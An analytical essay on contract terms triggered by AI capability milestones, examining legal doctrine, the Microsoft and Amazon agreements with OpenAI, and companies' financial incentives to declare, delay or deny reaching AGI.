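# Contract clauses triggered by AI capability, and the incentive to misreport it

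## What a capability trigger is and how it can be misreported

A capability trigger is a contract term that changes the parties' rights or duties when an AI system reaches a stated level of ability. Suppose a software company pays an AI developer for a licence to use every model the developer builds, and the licence ends when one of those models reaches "human-level" ability. The developer trains the models, keeps the unreleased versions, and is the only party that can test them fully. The software company, the counterparty, sees only the products the developer hands over. If the developer announces that its newest model has reached human level, the counterparty loses the licence and has little means of checking the claim. It would be just as hard for the counterparty to check whether a model had reached that level if the developer announced nothing for years while its models kept improving.

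Many kinds of contracts have this problem. Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, divide it into observability (one party cannot see what the other knows) and verifiability (a court knows less than either party and must rely on expensive evidence that each side selects in its own favor). A trigger such as "human-level ability" has both problems. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) analyzes a related case mathematically, in which an operator tells an insurer which AI model it will run but may then run a different one. The insurer monitors how often the running model fails and how often it attempts something destructive, and charges a penalty if those rates do not match what the declared model should produce. If a false report is profitable and the insurer cannot detect it, no finite penalty deters the operator, because the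 operator never expects to pay it.

### The trigger as a condition

Lawyers would analyse the trigger as a condition, or a close relative of one. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach*, defines a condition as an event, not certain to occur, that must occur before a party has to perform. A house buyer who must pay only if a bank approves the mortgage has a conditional duty, and so does a company that must pay a developer a bonus once a model passes an agreed test. In the hypothetical licence, the event instead ends an existing duty. Such an event is traditionally called a "condition subsequent", but the Restatement drops that name and treats the event as a discharge, meaning a release from the duty.

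A condition does not by itself oblige anyone to make the event happen. A developer that never builds a human-level model has broken no promise unless the contract also contains an efforts clause, which is a promise to make a stated level of effort.

The drafters of a capability trigger have to decide what the milestone is, who determines that a model has reached it, and what then changes. The milestone may be a description of ability, a score on a named test, or a proxy such as profit. A description comes closest to what the parties care about, but it is also the most open to dispute.

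A declaration, which is a party's formal statement under the contract that the milestone has been reached, is easily confused with a determination, which is the binding decision on whether it has. One body may make both, or the developer may make the declaration and someone else the determination. According to eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence Key to OpenAI & Microsoft Rift* (2025), the clause in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on a declaration by OpenAI's board. Other contracts send disputes to a court, to an arbitrator with powers much like a judge's, or to expert determination, in which a specialist settles a narrow factual question. Laster (2026), in *Georgia Security Solutions, LLC v. NewCBN, LLC*, places arbitration and expert determination at opposite ends of a spectrum that varies mainly in how much authority the parties hand over.

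The wording also determines whether the trigger is the achievement or its announcement. If the licence ends when a model "reaches" human level, it may end before anyone has noticed. In a comparable example in the Restatement, a cargo owner promises to pay freight on condition that the ship sail directly to port. The ship stops on the way, and the owner, unaware of the stop, refuses to pay. The refusal is not a breach, because the duty to pay had already ended. If the licence instead ends when the developer's board "declares" that a model has reached human level, it continues until the board does so, however capable the model is.

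When the trigger takes effect, it may change a licence, a payment, a share of revenue or a right to buy equity. The payoff jump is the sudden gain or loss to a party from this change. Its size and direction largely determine whether a developer would rather declare that the capability has been reached, delay declaring it or deny it.

### Five kinds of conduct

A developer that wants the trigger to take effect can announce the milestone before it believes any model has reached it. In the hypothetical, this would free the developer to sell its next models to the counterparty's rivals.

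A developer that prefers the contract as it stands has more options. It can conclude that a model qualifies but delay declaring it until a better date, perhaps after the next large licence payment. It can also deny that any model has reached the milestone while believing that one has. Delay and denial may cost the counterparty the same amount, but they leave different evidence. Somebody can later compare a denial with the developer's internal records, whereas a delay may involve no statement to compare.

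An outsider can't easily tell silence from delay, but a developer that keeps silent has no plan to report at all. Whether silence wrongs the counterparty depends on whether the developer had a duty to report. Courts sometimes supply a notice term that a contract lacks. In one of the Restatement's examples, a landlord promises to make interior repairs but keeps no right to enter the building, so the landlord has no duty to repair a fault it would not otherwise know about until the tenant reports it. The tenant has no duty to report the fault but has a reason to, because the tenant wants the repair. Such a term would do little for a counterparty waiting to hear about a milestone that the developer would rather not mention.

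Finally, the developer can change the tests or the product to avoid the question of whether the threshold has been met. It might retire the benchmark that the contract names, stop training a model just short of the threshold, or split one general system into several narrow tools, none of which is human-level alone. Misreporting means stating capability as higher or lower than the developer believes it to be, or withholding or delaying what it knows. A developer that changes the product may do none of this. If everything it tells the counterparty is true, it is harder to accuse of lying, and the dispute shifts towards what it was free to do with its own technology.

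### Honest disagreement and false reports

A developer can also be wrong, or disagree with every outside expert, without misreporting anything. "Human-level" has no settled meaning, and neither does "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the phrase AI companies more often use for a system with broad human ability. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, now talks about "superintelligence", meaning AI that does things humans cannot do, or does a job such as US president better than a human, and calls that definition woolly too. Two people who agree on every test result could still disagree about whether a model fits these terms.

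Building contracts raise the same issue, and the Restatement's treatment of them carries over fairly well. An owner promises $20,000 for repairs, payable when the owner's architect is satisfied and issues a certificate. The architect refuses and explains why, but other experts think the work is fine. The builder has no claim, even though the architect's judgment was unreasonable, because the parties agreed to rely on the architect's honest judgment. If the architect admits to being satisfied but still refuses the certificate, the owner must pay, because the certificate was only evidence of that satisfaction. The builder also has a claim if the architect never inspected the work properly and gave no reasons, or made a gross mistake about the facts.

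A developer's board could be in the same position as the architect. It can study the test results and honestly conclude that the model falls short of the milestone, even if most experts disagree. But it makes a false report if it tells the counterparty that the model falls short while telling its own staff that the model has reached the milestone. Internal messages and test records would matter more in such a dispute than a poll of outside experts, because the question is what the board believed.

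The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the Restatement's rule concerns an independent architect and makes the owner pay if the owner persuaded the architect to refuse. A developer's board decides a matter in which its own company has money at stake, which makes it easier for the board to sincerely believe whatever benefits the company. A counterparty that accepts this arrangement takes on a risk that the builder did not.

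### Two comparisons from company acquisitions

Courts have decided few if any disputes over capability triggers, but they have long experience with two terms in contracts for buying companies.

The first is the material adverse change (MAC) clause, which lets a buyer refuse to complete a purchase if the target company has suffered serious, lasting harm. Delaware contracts usually say "material adverse effect". Choi and Triantis describe the harm as a material change in the target's financial condition, assets, liabilities, business or operations. They say the typical clause is still vague and contains no figures, although commentators have called for numerical thresholds since the economic shock of 2001. *Material Adverse Change Clauses and Acquisition Dynamics* found these clauses in over 90% of acquisition agreements, and traced more than half of terminated acquisitions and 60% of renegotiated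 ones to material adverse events. The renegotiations changed the price by 13 to 15%. The seller runs the business until the deal closes and knows its condition best, so it has the means and a reason to play down bad news. A buyer who regrets the price has a reason to exaggerate bad news. *Understanding MACs* treats the clause as a response to moral hazard, the temptation for each side to act at the other's expense while the deal is pending. A seller who knows the buyer can walk away has a reason to keep investing in the business.

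An earnout is a part of the purchase price that the buyer pays only if the acquired business reaches agreed milestones after the sale. Weinstein, Schwenkel and Shaw, in *The Enduring Allure and Perennial Pitfalls of Earnouts*, explain that when buyer and seller cannot agree on what a business will earn, they can make part of the price depend on what it does earn. They cite a survey of 139 private deals from 2016 and early 2017 in which about 28% had an earnout. The deferred part is typically 25% to 30% of the total price, according to Nossaman's *Delaware Courts Sharpen Focus on Earn Outs*. The milestone is often a revenue or profit figure, but it can be a single event, such as a regulator's approval of a new drug, which is closest to a capability trigger. Because the buyer runs the business after the sale, it influences whether the milestone is reached. In many contracts the buyer also calculates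 the result and reports it to the seller, who has a fixed time to object before an independent accountant takes over. Business Law Today's *The Ins and Outs of Earn-Outs* (2022) quotes a warning that an earnout often "converts today's disagreement over price into tomorrow's litigation over the outcome".

MAC clauses and earnouts are useful comparisons because they make large sums depend on a disputed event that one party sees or controls better than the other. Neither matches a capability trigger exactly, because revenue is recorded in accounts and a public agency approves drugs, while a developer's unreleased model may leave no trace outside the company. Courts that have struggled with earnouts would probably find it harder to decide whether a model is "human-level".

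### Delaware and three legal rules

Most of the relevant decisions come from Delaware, whose law governs many large US acquisitions. *Delaware Dominant in Choice of Law for Merger Agreements* (2010) reports research by Matthew Cain and Steven Davidoff, who found that about 66% of merger agreements between public companies from 2004 to 2008 chose Delaware law. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *From “Dexit” to “Dentry”*, based on a March 2026 article, still calls Delaware the dominant choice, including for some companies incorporated elsewhere. A dispute over a capability trigger could be decided differently under another state's law. For example, Delaware courts do not ordinarily imply a duty to work towards an earnout, but Weinstein and colleagues note that California and Massachusetts imply a duty of reasonable efforts, at least where the contract does not disclaim it.

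One of three rules that recur in these decisions is the burden of proof, the task of persuading the court of a disputed fact. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party that carries the burden loses. The burden can fall on a party that says an event has ended its duty to pay, as in a milestone dispute included in the law firm Morris James's summaries of earnout rulings. With a capability trigger, one side holds most of the evidence, so who carries the burden may decide the outcome.

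The implied covenant of good faith is a duty that courts read into a contract to fill gaps the parties did not foresee. Business Law Today's *The ‘Officious Bystander’ and the Implied Covenant of Good Faith* quotes the Delaware Supreme Court, which calls the covenant a "limited 'gap-filler'" that cannot contradict express terms. According to Sidley's *Mind the Gap*, the covenant applies when an unforeseen development threatens the bargain or when the contract gives one party discretion over a central matter. A clause that lets the developer's board decide whether to declare that the capability trigger has been met seems to give the developer that kind of discretion.

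Under the prevention doctrine, a party whose breach helped cause a condition to fail may not rely on that failure. The Restatement gives the example of a factory buyer who owes the seller a $100,000 bonus if first-year profits pass a stated amount. After six months the buyer sells the factory to someone who dismantles it, so there is no first-year profit to measure. If the buyer's failure to keep the factory running was a breach of good faith that contributed materially to the missed target, the seller can claim the bonus unless the buyer proves that profits would have fallen short anyway.

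## The Microsoft and Amazon contracts with OpenAI

The hypothetical licence described earlier is a simplified version of a real one. From 2019, Microsoft held rights to OpenAI's technology under a contract that would reduce those rights if OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies amended the contract in 2021, 2023, 2025 and 2026, and the last amendment removed most or all of the AGI clause. They published summaries of the 2025 and 2026 terms. The evidence for the earlier terms comes from a trial exhibit, a court order, testimony and press reports, and these sources conflict in places.

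### Why OpenAI wanted the clause

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its incorporation papers committed it to developing AI for the public benefit and ruled out private gain, according to techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a repost of The Verge's running list of exhibits from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company he co-founded. By 2017 the founders worried that building AGI would take more money than donors would give. In response, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, in March 2019, with a fixed cap on investors' returns, according to a January 2026 court order in the lawsuit, reproduced in FindLaw's *Elon MUSK, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel ALTMAN, et al., Defendants* (2026).

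In an August 2018 term sheet, OpenAI advised investors to view their investment in the spirit of a donation, because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. OpenAI also put its mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), explains most clearly why the deal had a limit. OpenAI needed a great deal of capital for computing power, and the obvious way to get it was to build a product, but that would have changed the company's focus. It would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI could then finance its research by selling the early results while keeping AGI itself, which it had promised to use for everyone. Fortune (2019)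 quoted Altman at the time as saying that the creation of AGI would be the most important technological development in human history, a belief that would give a company good reason not to sign AGI away for $1 billion.

Altman gave Musk a similar explanation in a text message in October 2022, writing that OpenAI had needed both a large amount of capital and some way to give AGI to humanity. He was defending the limit on how much money investors could take out, but the Microsoft licence's limit on which technology Microsoft could use had the same purpose.

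Microsoft probably gave up little by agreeing to the clause. The Reuters column carried by The Daily Star calls it an easy concession at the time because AGI was still a fairly abstract idea.

### The 2019 contract

The 2019 contract is 36 pages long and became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The wording comes almost unchanged from OpenAI's April 2018 charter.

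The one small difference is that the charter uses "systems" and the contract uses "a system". This may be accidental, and many contracts contain a standard term under which the singular includes the plural. On a strict reading, though, a single system would have to outperform people at most valuable work, and a family of specialised products that did so collectively would not count. The definition also doesn't specify how to measure this. As the Reuters column points out, it is hard to know whether a system outperforms people at most work before employers have used it, and laws or ethical objections could delay that for years.

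According to press accounts, including the eDiscovery Today article cited earlier, the decision belonged to OpenAI's board, which at the time was the board of the nonprofit. Under the 2018 term sheet, the directors owed legal duties only to the nonprofit, not to the subsidiary's limited partners. Microsoft became a limited partner through its 2019 investment. So if the final agreements followed the term sheet, the directors who could end Microsoft's licence had no legal duty to consider the company's interests.

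Microsoft appears to have had only weak ways to contest a finding by OpenAI's board. The companies presented outside verification as a new feature in October 2025, which implies there was none before. Without it, Microsoft would have had to argue with the board or go to court. A court that treated the board like the Restatement's architect would not have overturned an honest finding just because most experts disagreed.

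At first, Microsoft had little to lose from the AGI clause. According to the court order, the 2019 agreement made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and gave it an exclusive licence to commercialise one OpenAI model for one year. Microsoft also had a claim on up to $20 billion of OpenAI LP's profits. Fortune (2024) reported OpenAI's own account of the clause, in which achieving AGI ended the licence. Nothing in that account ended the claim on profits.

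In 2020 Microsoft obtained exclusive rights to GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT, but Altman told Musk that OpenAI could still sell access to the model and that Microsoft had a copy to use in its own products. In March 2021 Microsoft invested another $2 billion, and the companies expanded its rights to commercialise the technology. The clause had originally put a year's use of a single model at risk, and with these deals it came to cover a growing part of Microsoft's AI business.

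### The profit test of 2023

In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft agreed to invest a further $10 billion in OpenAI and again received broader rights. By then it relied heavily on OpenAI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had been "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP [intellectual property] development" to OpenAI, GeekWire reported from the trial. He said Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, and had taken scarce computing resources away from its own AI teams. In an April 2022 email, he had worried about Microsoft becoming IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. If the licence had ended in 2023, Microsoft would have had no equivalent technology of its own.

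The 2023 agreement added a test called "sufficient AGI". The Information, a technology news outlet, described it in December 2024 from documents that OpenAI had given to investors, and Willison quotes a summary of that report. Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, a total of about $100 billion according to the documents.

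The limits on Microsoft's returns, listed in the court order, help explain the size of the $100 billion figure. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on its 2019 investment, $12 billion on its 2021 investment and $60 billion on its 2023 investment. These limits add up to $92 billion, the same return that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected in a memo to its board in January 2023. If the $100 billion included all of this, most of it was Microsoft's own maximum return, and Microsoft would have kept its rights until OpenAI had a system capable of earning enough to pay that return in full.

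The match isn't exact, and trial testimony complicates it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said OpenAI would have had to make $275 billion to pay every investor its target under the 2023 agreement, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. So the $100 billion must have covered a smaller group of investors or an earlier set of terms.

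The threshold may also have been rising. According to the court order, the $60 billion ceiling was to increase by 20% a year starting in January 2025, which would bring it to about $124 billion after the fourth increase in January 2028. If the test was based on what investors were owed rather than a fixed sum, the contract's definition of AGI would have become harder to meet each year, however good the models became.

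A profit figure is easier to dispute with evidence than "most economically valuable work", and in that respect the test gave Microsoft better grounds for objecting. But the test was based on what OpenAI's systems were able to earn, and a company's accounts show only what it has earned. OpenAI could have relied on an optimistic sales forecast years before it made the money, and Microsoft could have responded with a more pessimistic one.

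It is less clear how the profit test related to a finding of AGI by the board. The phrase "only when" in The Information's report suggests that the board could not trigger the clause until the profit test was met. Wired's two 2025 articles on the clause differ on whether a finding by the board was enough to cut off Microsoft's access or the profit test had to be met as well. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pointed out that the 2023 deal had expanded Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology to include AGI. This would fit an arrangement in which Microsoft kept its access after the board found AGI and lost it only when "sufficient AGI" arrived. However, Molo was trying to show how much OpenAI had given away, and in March 2024 Fortune was still reporting that the licence ended at AGI.

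OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's licence with a board vote if the board's finding was enough. If the profit test also applied, Microsoft was probably safe for years, because OpenAI was a young company and would have found it hard in 2023 or 2024 to defend a claim that its systems could earn $100 billion.

### The expert panel of October 2025

On October 28, 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement as part of a reorganization of OpenAI. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft received about 27% of it, a stake then worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI (2025) also announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

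The announcement did not define AGI. This omission matters because the 2023 test was based on investors' maximum profits, and the reorganization removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. The companies may have kept the $100 billion figure, replaced it, or returned to the 2019 wording alone.

For Microsoft, the panel was clearly better than a decision by OpenAI's board. Before, a mistaken or self-serving declaration could have taken effect and stood until a court reversed it, but under the new terms the important consequences had to wait for the panel's decision. OpenAI did not announce who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see, how long they would have, or whether Microsoft could put its own case to them. The legal force of their decision depended on wording that neither company published. The process also started only when OpenAI declared AGI, and the announcement mentioned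 no way for Microsoft or the panel to start it if OpenAI made no declaration.

A declaration of AGI evidently had to be more formal than a remark. According to the Reuters column, Altman said "we built AGI" in a podcast late in 2025, adding that it had not changed the world much. In February 2026 the companies still described Microsoft's licence as exclusive, although the exclusivity was supposed to last only until AGI.

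The October agreement divided Microsoft's rights into parts that ended at different times. The table compares these terms with those OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, 2026. Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service, and an API is an interface that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive licence, and exclusive supply of the API through Azure | Until AGI | Ended |
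| Use of models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Use of confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI, or through 2030 if that came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI, with payment spread over a longer period | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Permitted, alone or with others, with limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology before a declaration | Not mentioned |

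Under the October terms, AGI would no longer have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's models. Microsoft could have kept using them, including post-AGI models subject to "appropriate safety guardrails", in products such as its Copilot assistant until the end of 2032. But it would have lost its exclusivity, so rival cloud companies could have sold the same models.

OpenAI defined research methods as the confidential methods used to develop its models. The category excluded the models' architecture, their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for running and fine-tuning them, and Microsoft kept its rights to all of those. But OpenAI did count models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as research. If OpenAI had trained a model that the panel accepted as AGI and decided to use it only inside the company, Microsoft's rights to that model would apparently have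 ended with the panel's decision. Microsoft could have used the same model through 2032 if OpenAI had intended to release it as a product. Microsoft's rights to a model could therefore have depended on OpenAI's plans for it, which Microsoft would have found hard to check.

The revenue-share payments were probably the largest sum directly at stake. OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to the Reuters column, and would have stopped owing a share of new revenue once the panel verified AGI. Before the April amendment, the companies had announced no other end point for the revenue share, so without verified AGI the payments could have continued indefinitely.

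OpenAI's summary also gave the terms different end points. Exclusivity lasted "until" AGI, the limits on Microsoft's computing power applied before AGI was "declared", and the revenue share lasted until the panel "verifies" AGI. The blog post may just have been loosely worded. If the contract made the same distinctions and the panel took months to examine a declaration, the limits on Microsoft would have ended at once, while OpenAI would have continued to owe the revenue share. The parties could have disputed whether exclusivity had ended during those months.

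The new contract also let Microsoft pursue AGI independently. OpenAI announced that Microsoft could "now" do so, which implies that the earlier contract had restricted it. The remaining limits on computing power applied only if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology, and they were far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. Microsoft could now begin to reduce the dependence that Nadella had described, and an AGI declaration would harm it less if it had strong models of its own.

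### From an unchanged definition to an amended contract

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, including a large commitment from Amazon, whose cloud business competes with Microsoft's Azure. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft published a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) to reassure people that the new deals had not changed their existing agreement. They said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were the same as before. This confirmed that the panel and the October terms remained in force, but the companies still did not publish the definition the panel would apply.

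The arrangement lasted two more months. Under the April amendment, the revenue share payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows the company, and techyes (2026), again carrying The Verge's reporting, came to the same conclusion.

They are clearly right about the payments, which OpenAI can no longer end by declaring AGI and which no longer depend on a panel's decision. Microsoft's rights to use models and products were already set to end in 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, and the exclusivity that AGI would have ended is already gone. The only open question is Microsoft's rights to the research methods, which in October depended partly on the panel. OpenAI's April announcement doesn't mention them. The companies may have dropped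 that condition along with the others, or it may remain in the contract with much less money depending on it.

Each side gave up something to end the uncertainty. Microsoft lost its exclusive licence and accepted a cap on OpenAI's payments, which The Information put at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. At a rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of revenue. In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and a declaration of AGI could no longer end OpenAI's payments early. OpenAI lost that way of ending the payments but gained the cap and the right to sell all its products through any cloud company. Directions on Microsoft reports that Microsoft had hinted at disputing OpenAI's deal with Amazon but never took legal action, so the amendment also settled this more immediate disagreement.

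OpenAI explained the change as a way to give both companies more certainty and predictability. It did not mention AGI.

### Amazon's undisclosed milestone

Amazon's February 2026 commitment makes a payment due when a milestone is reached, whereas a milestone in the Microsoft contract would have ended rights and payments. According to GeekWire's analysis of filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion. It had to pay $15 billion by March 31, 2026, and committed to buying about $35 billion of further shares later.

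Amazon may buy the remaining shares at any time, but it must buy all of them after either of two events. One is an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of OpenAI's shares to the public. Once OpenAI has filed for an IPO confidentially and notified Amazon, Amazon must complete the purchase within four weeks of the notice or five business days of the public filing, whichever is later. The other is a "Mandatory Funding Event", after which Amazon has five business days. The public copy of the filing leaves out the definition of this event.

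An IPO is easy to verify because a company leaves a record at the SEC when it goes public. The hidden milestone could be almost anything, though The Verge and others guessed that it was AGI. The Information reported that part of Amazon's money could depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI.

Altman was asked about this on CNBC when he and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced the deal. "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," he said. GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. Taken literally, though, he ruled out only deals that stop at AGI, as the Microsoft licence was supposed to. A deal in which AGI triggers a $35 billion payment would be consistent with what he said. He may have meant to rule out both, but the remark is weak evidence for an investor trying to work out what the milestone is.

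The filing establishes that a milestone exists, that it is separate from an IPO, and that Amazon must pay quickly once it occurs. A revenue or computing-capacity target would fit these terms as well as AGI would. The public copy also omits the conditions OpenAI must meet before Amazon buys the shares, the events that would cancel the commitment, and the definition of a material breach. The $35 billion commitment ends if the companies' separate, unpublished collaboration agreement terminates. The public documents therefore do not show who decides that the milestone has occurred, or what Amazon can do if it disagrees.

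Under the visible enforcement terms, if Amazon refused to pay, OpenAI could ask a court to order the purchase or seek damages up to the unpaid amount. Both companies waived a jury trial, so a judge would hear the case. Amazon's obligation expires on December 31, 2028, so a dispute about when OpenAI reached the milestone could matter as much as one about whether it did.

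## When it pays to declare, delay or deny

Reaching the milestone would have let OpenAI stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and reaching Amazon's undisclosed milestone may still bring OpenAI $35 billion. Gains of that size give a developer a reason to declare early, but it has to weigh them against the chance that the declaration fails and the consequences if it does.

### The decision to declare

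Let J be the developer's payoff jump and q the chance that whoever makes the determination upholds the declaration. K is the developer's loss if they reject it, including damages and lost business, and D is the cost of the dispute, which the developer pays either way. Declaring pays when

qJ > (1 − q)K + D

In an invented case, a successful declaration is worth $20 billion to the developer, a rejected one costs it $5 billion, and the dispute costs it $1 billion either way. Declaring pays on average if q, the chance of winning, is above 0.24, so a developer with a one-in-four chance should declare even though it will probably lose the dispute.

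What the developer believes about its own model affects the inequality only through q and K. A false declaration is presumably harder to defend, and it costs more if internal messages contradict it. The trigger works as the parties intended only if a true declaration has more than a 24% chance of success and a false one has less. A milestone defined as a score on a secure public test would probably meet that condition. With a milestone like "human-level ability", the chances might be 50% for a true declaration and 30% for a false one, so the developer would gain by declaring in both cases.

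A larger penalty can deter false declarations, but one that is too large also deters true ones. If K is $10 billion, the break-even chance rises to about 37%, so a false declaration no longer pays but a true one still does. If K is $20 billion, the break-even chance rises to 52.5%, and the developer keeps quiet even when it has reached the milestone. To choose the right penalty, the drafters would have to estimate years in advance how a court or panel would treat each kind of claim.

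By the same calculation, an honest developer can be better off waiting. Suppose it believes its newest model qualifies but puts its chance of proving it at only 30%. With the original figures, declaring now is worth $1.5 billion. If next year's model would raise the chance to 60%, declaring then would be worth $9 billion. The developer therefore gains by waiting unless the extra year under the contract costs it more than $7.5 billion. It has less reason to wait if the contract allows a second declaration after a rejection.

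### When the milestone costs the developer money

Suppose instead that the trigger costs the developer $20 billion. Reporting the milestone makes that loss certain, while the developer loses nothing by staying silent unless someone finds out. Silence pays when the chance of exposure multiplied by the total loss from exposure is less than $20 billion. If exposure would cost $30 billion (the original $20 billion plus $10 billion in damages and lost business), silence pays as long as the chance of exposure is below two thirds.

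A contract doesn't deter a developer from staying silent if the only penalty is paying what it already owed, because the developer then saves money on average by staying silent unless exposure is certain. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the total loss would have to reach $200 billion before reporting became cheaper, and no court is likely to award that much. Raising the chance of exposure is usually more realistic than raising the penalty.

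Delay can pay even when exposure is certain. At an interest rate of 5%, putting off a $20 billion payment for a year is worth about $1 billion, unless the contract charges interest or a late fee.

These calculations assume a developer that cares only about expected money. Directors who fear being sued personally would want better odds before lying, and a nonprofit board might declare AGI at a financial loss because it thought its mission required it.

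### Release, payment and burden

A trigger can release the developer from a duty, pay it, or burden it, and the likely misreport differs accordingly.

If reaching a capability threshold releases the developer from a duty, the developer is tempted to overstate capability, and more so the heavier the duty. It has little reason to declare early to escape an exclusive licence on one model for one year, but a strong reason if the licence covers every model for a decade. But if the developer also depends on the contract, for example because the counterparty supplies its computing power, it would do better to delay the declaration until it has another supplier.

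A payment also gives the developer a reason to overstate its AI's capability, especially if the right to the payment expires. In the last month before the deadline, a developer with a weak claim has nothing to gain from waiting for a stronger one. But the developer's gain is often much smaller than the full payment. Amazon would receive shares for its $35 billion, so OpenAI would gain only the difference between that money and what other investors would pay for the same shares. If they would pay as much, OpenAI would gain little from a false declaration.

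When reaching a milestone would impose a burden on the developer, the developer is tempted to stay silent, deny reaching it or understate what its models can do. The counterparty usually has the opposite interest, so it would dispute a claim that a milestone had released the developer from an obligation, and would look for evidence that a milestone imposing a burden had been reached.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but suggests a typical condition, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It is a public statement of principle rather than a commercial contract, and it names no counterparty, sets no price and appoints nobody to decide whether the condition has been met.

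Keeping the promise would require OpenAI to stop competing when winning looked most valuable. OpenAI could avoid this by putting the rival's chance of success at 45% instead of 55%, and later events could hardly prove that forecast dishonest, because a project with a 45% chance often succeeds. It could also decide that the rival was not safety-conscious enough, or announce that it was closer to AGI than the rival was. Because the condition depends on which developer is closer, the burden it imposes could lead a developer to overstate its own capability.

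OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites this promise as part of an attempt to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The promise can have added little financial incentive, since it is hard to see who could have claimed damages if OpenAI had ignored it. Any restraint had to come from the company's staff, directors and public reputation.

A promise of this kind is also easy to withdraw. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) does not repeat the promise and writes only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" before going further. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the commitment to step aside, although OpenAI still had the charter on its website in August 2026. By contrast, a developer that wanted to drop a burden from a contract would need the counterparty's consent, and would probably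 have to pay for it.

OpenAI has since proposed another burden tied to capability. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two want AI companies to agree on those limits and to put safeguards in place before each step up. If the safeguards were expensive or slow to put in place, a company that had reached the next step would have a reason to deny it.

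### The value of a threat to declare

A developer can profit from a trigger without declaring. Suppose a successful declaration would move $20 billion from the counterparty to the developer, both sides give a declaration a 30% chance of success, K is zero and each side would spend $1 billion on the dispute. The developer would expect to gain $6 billion from litigation, or $5 billion after costs. The counterparty would expect to lose $7 billion, including its own costs. Any settlement between $5 billion and $7 billion is better for both than litigation, so the developer can collect about $6 billion even though both sides think the claim would probably fail.

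The threat works only if the developer would gain by carrying it out. On these figures, it would gain if its chance of success were above 5%. If rejection would also cost it $5 billion in lost business with other customers, its expected gain from litigation falls to $1.5 billion. It might then settle for little more than that, though the counterparty would still be willing to pay up to $7 billion.

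To settle, the two sides must also roughly agree on the claim's chance of success. If the developer puts that chance at 45% and the counterparty puts it at 30%, the developer wants at least $8 billion and the counterparty will pay no more than $7 billion. With these costs, they can't settle once the developer's estimate is more than ten percentage points above the counterparty's. Differences that large seem likely when the milestone is a phrase like "human-level".

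The counterparty may lose more than the developer would gain. If losing the licence would cost the counterparty $40 billion, because it has built its products around the developer's models, it would pay up to $13 billion to avoid the same 30% risk. A developer that has not declared can also repeat the threat at every renegotiation until the contract ends or the counterparty buys out the clause, but a failed declaration would weaken that threat. The April 2026 amendment to the Microsoft contract partly resembles such a buyout.

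### What silence reveals

So far the counterparty has been passive, but it can draw conclusions from what the developer says and leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller whose box may hold any number of apples up to 100. The seller can be vague or say nothing, but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer expects exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same logic, the buyer concludes that the box is empty if the seller says nothing.

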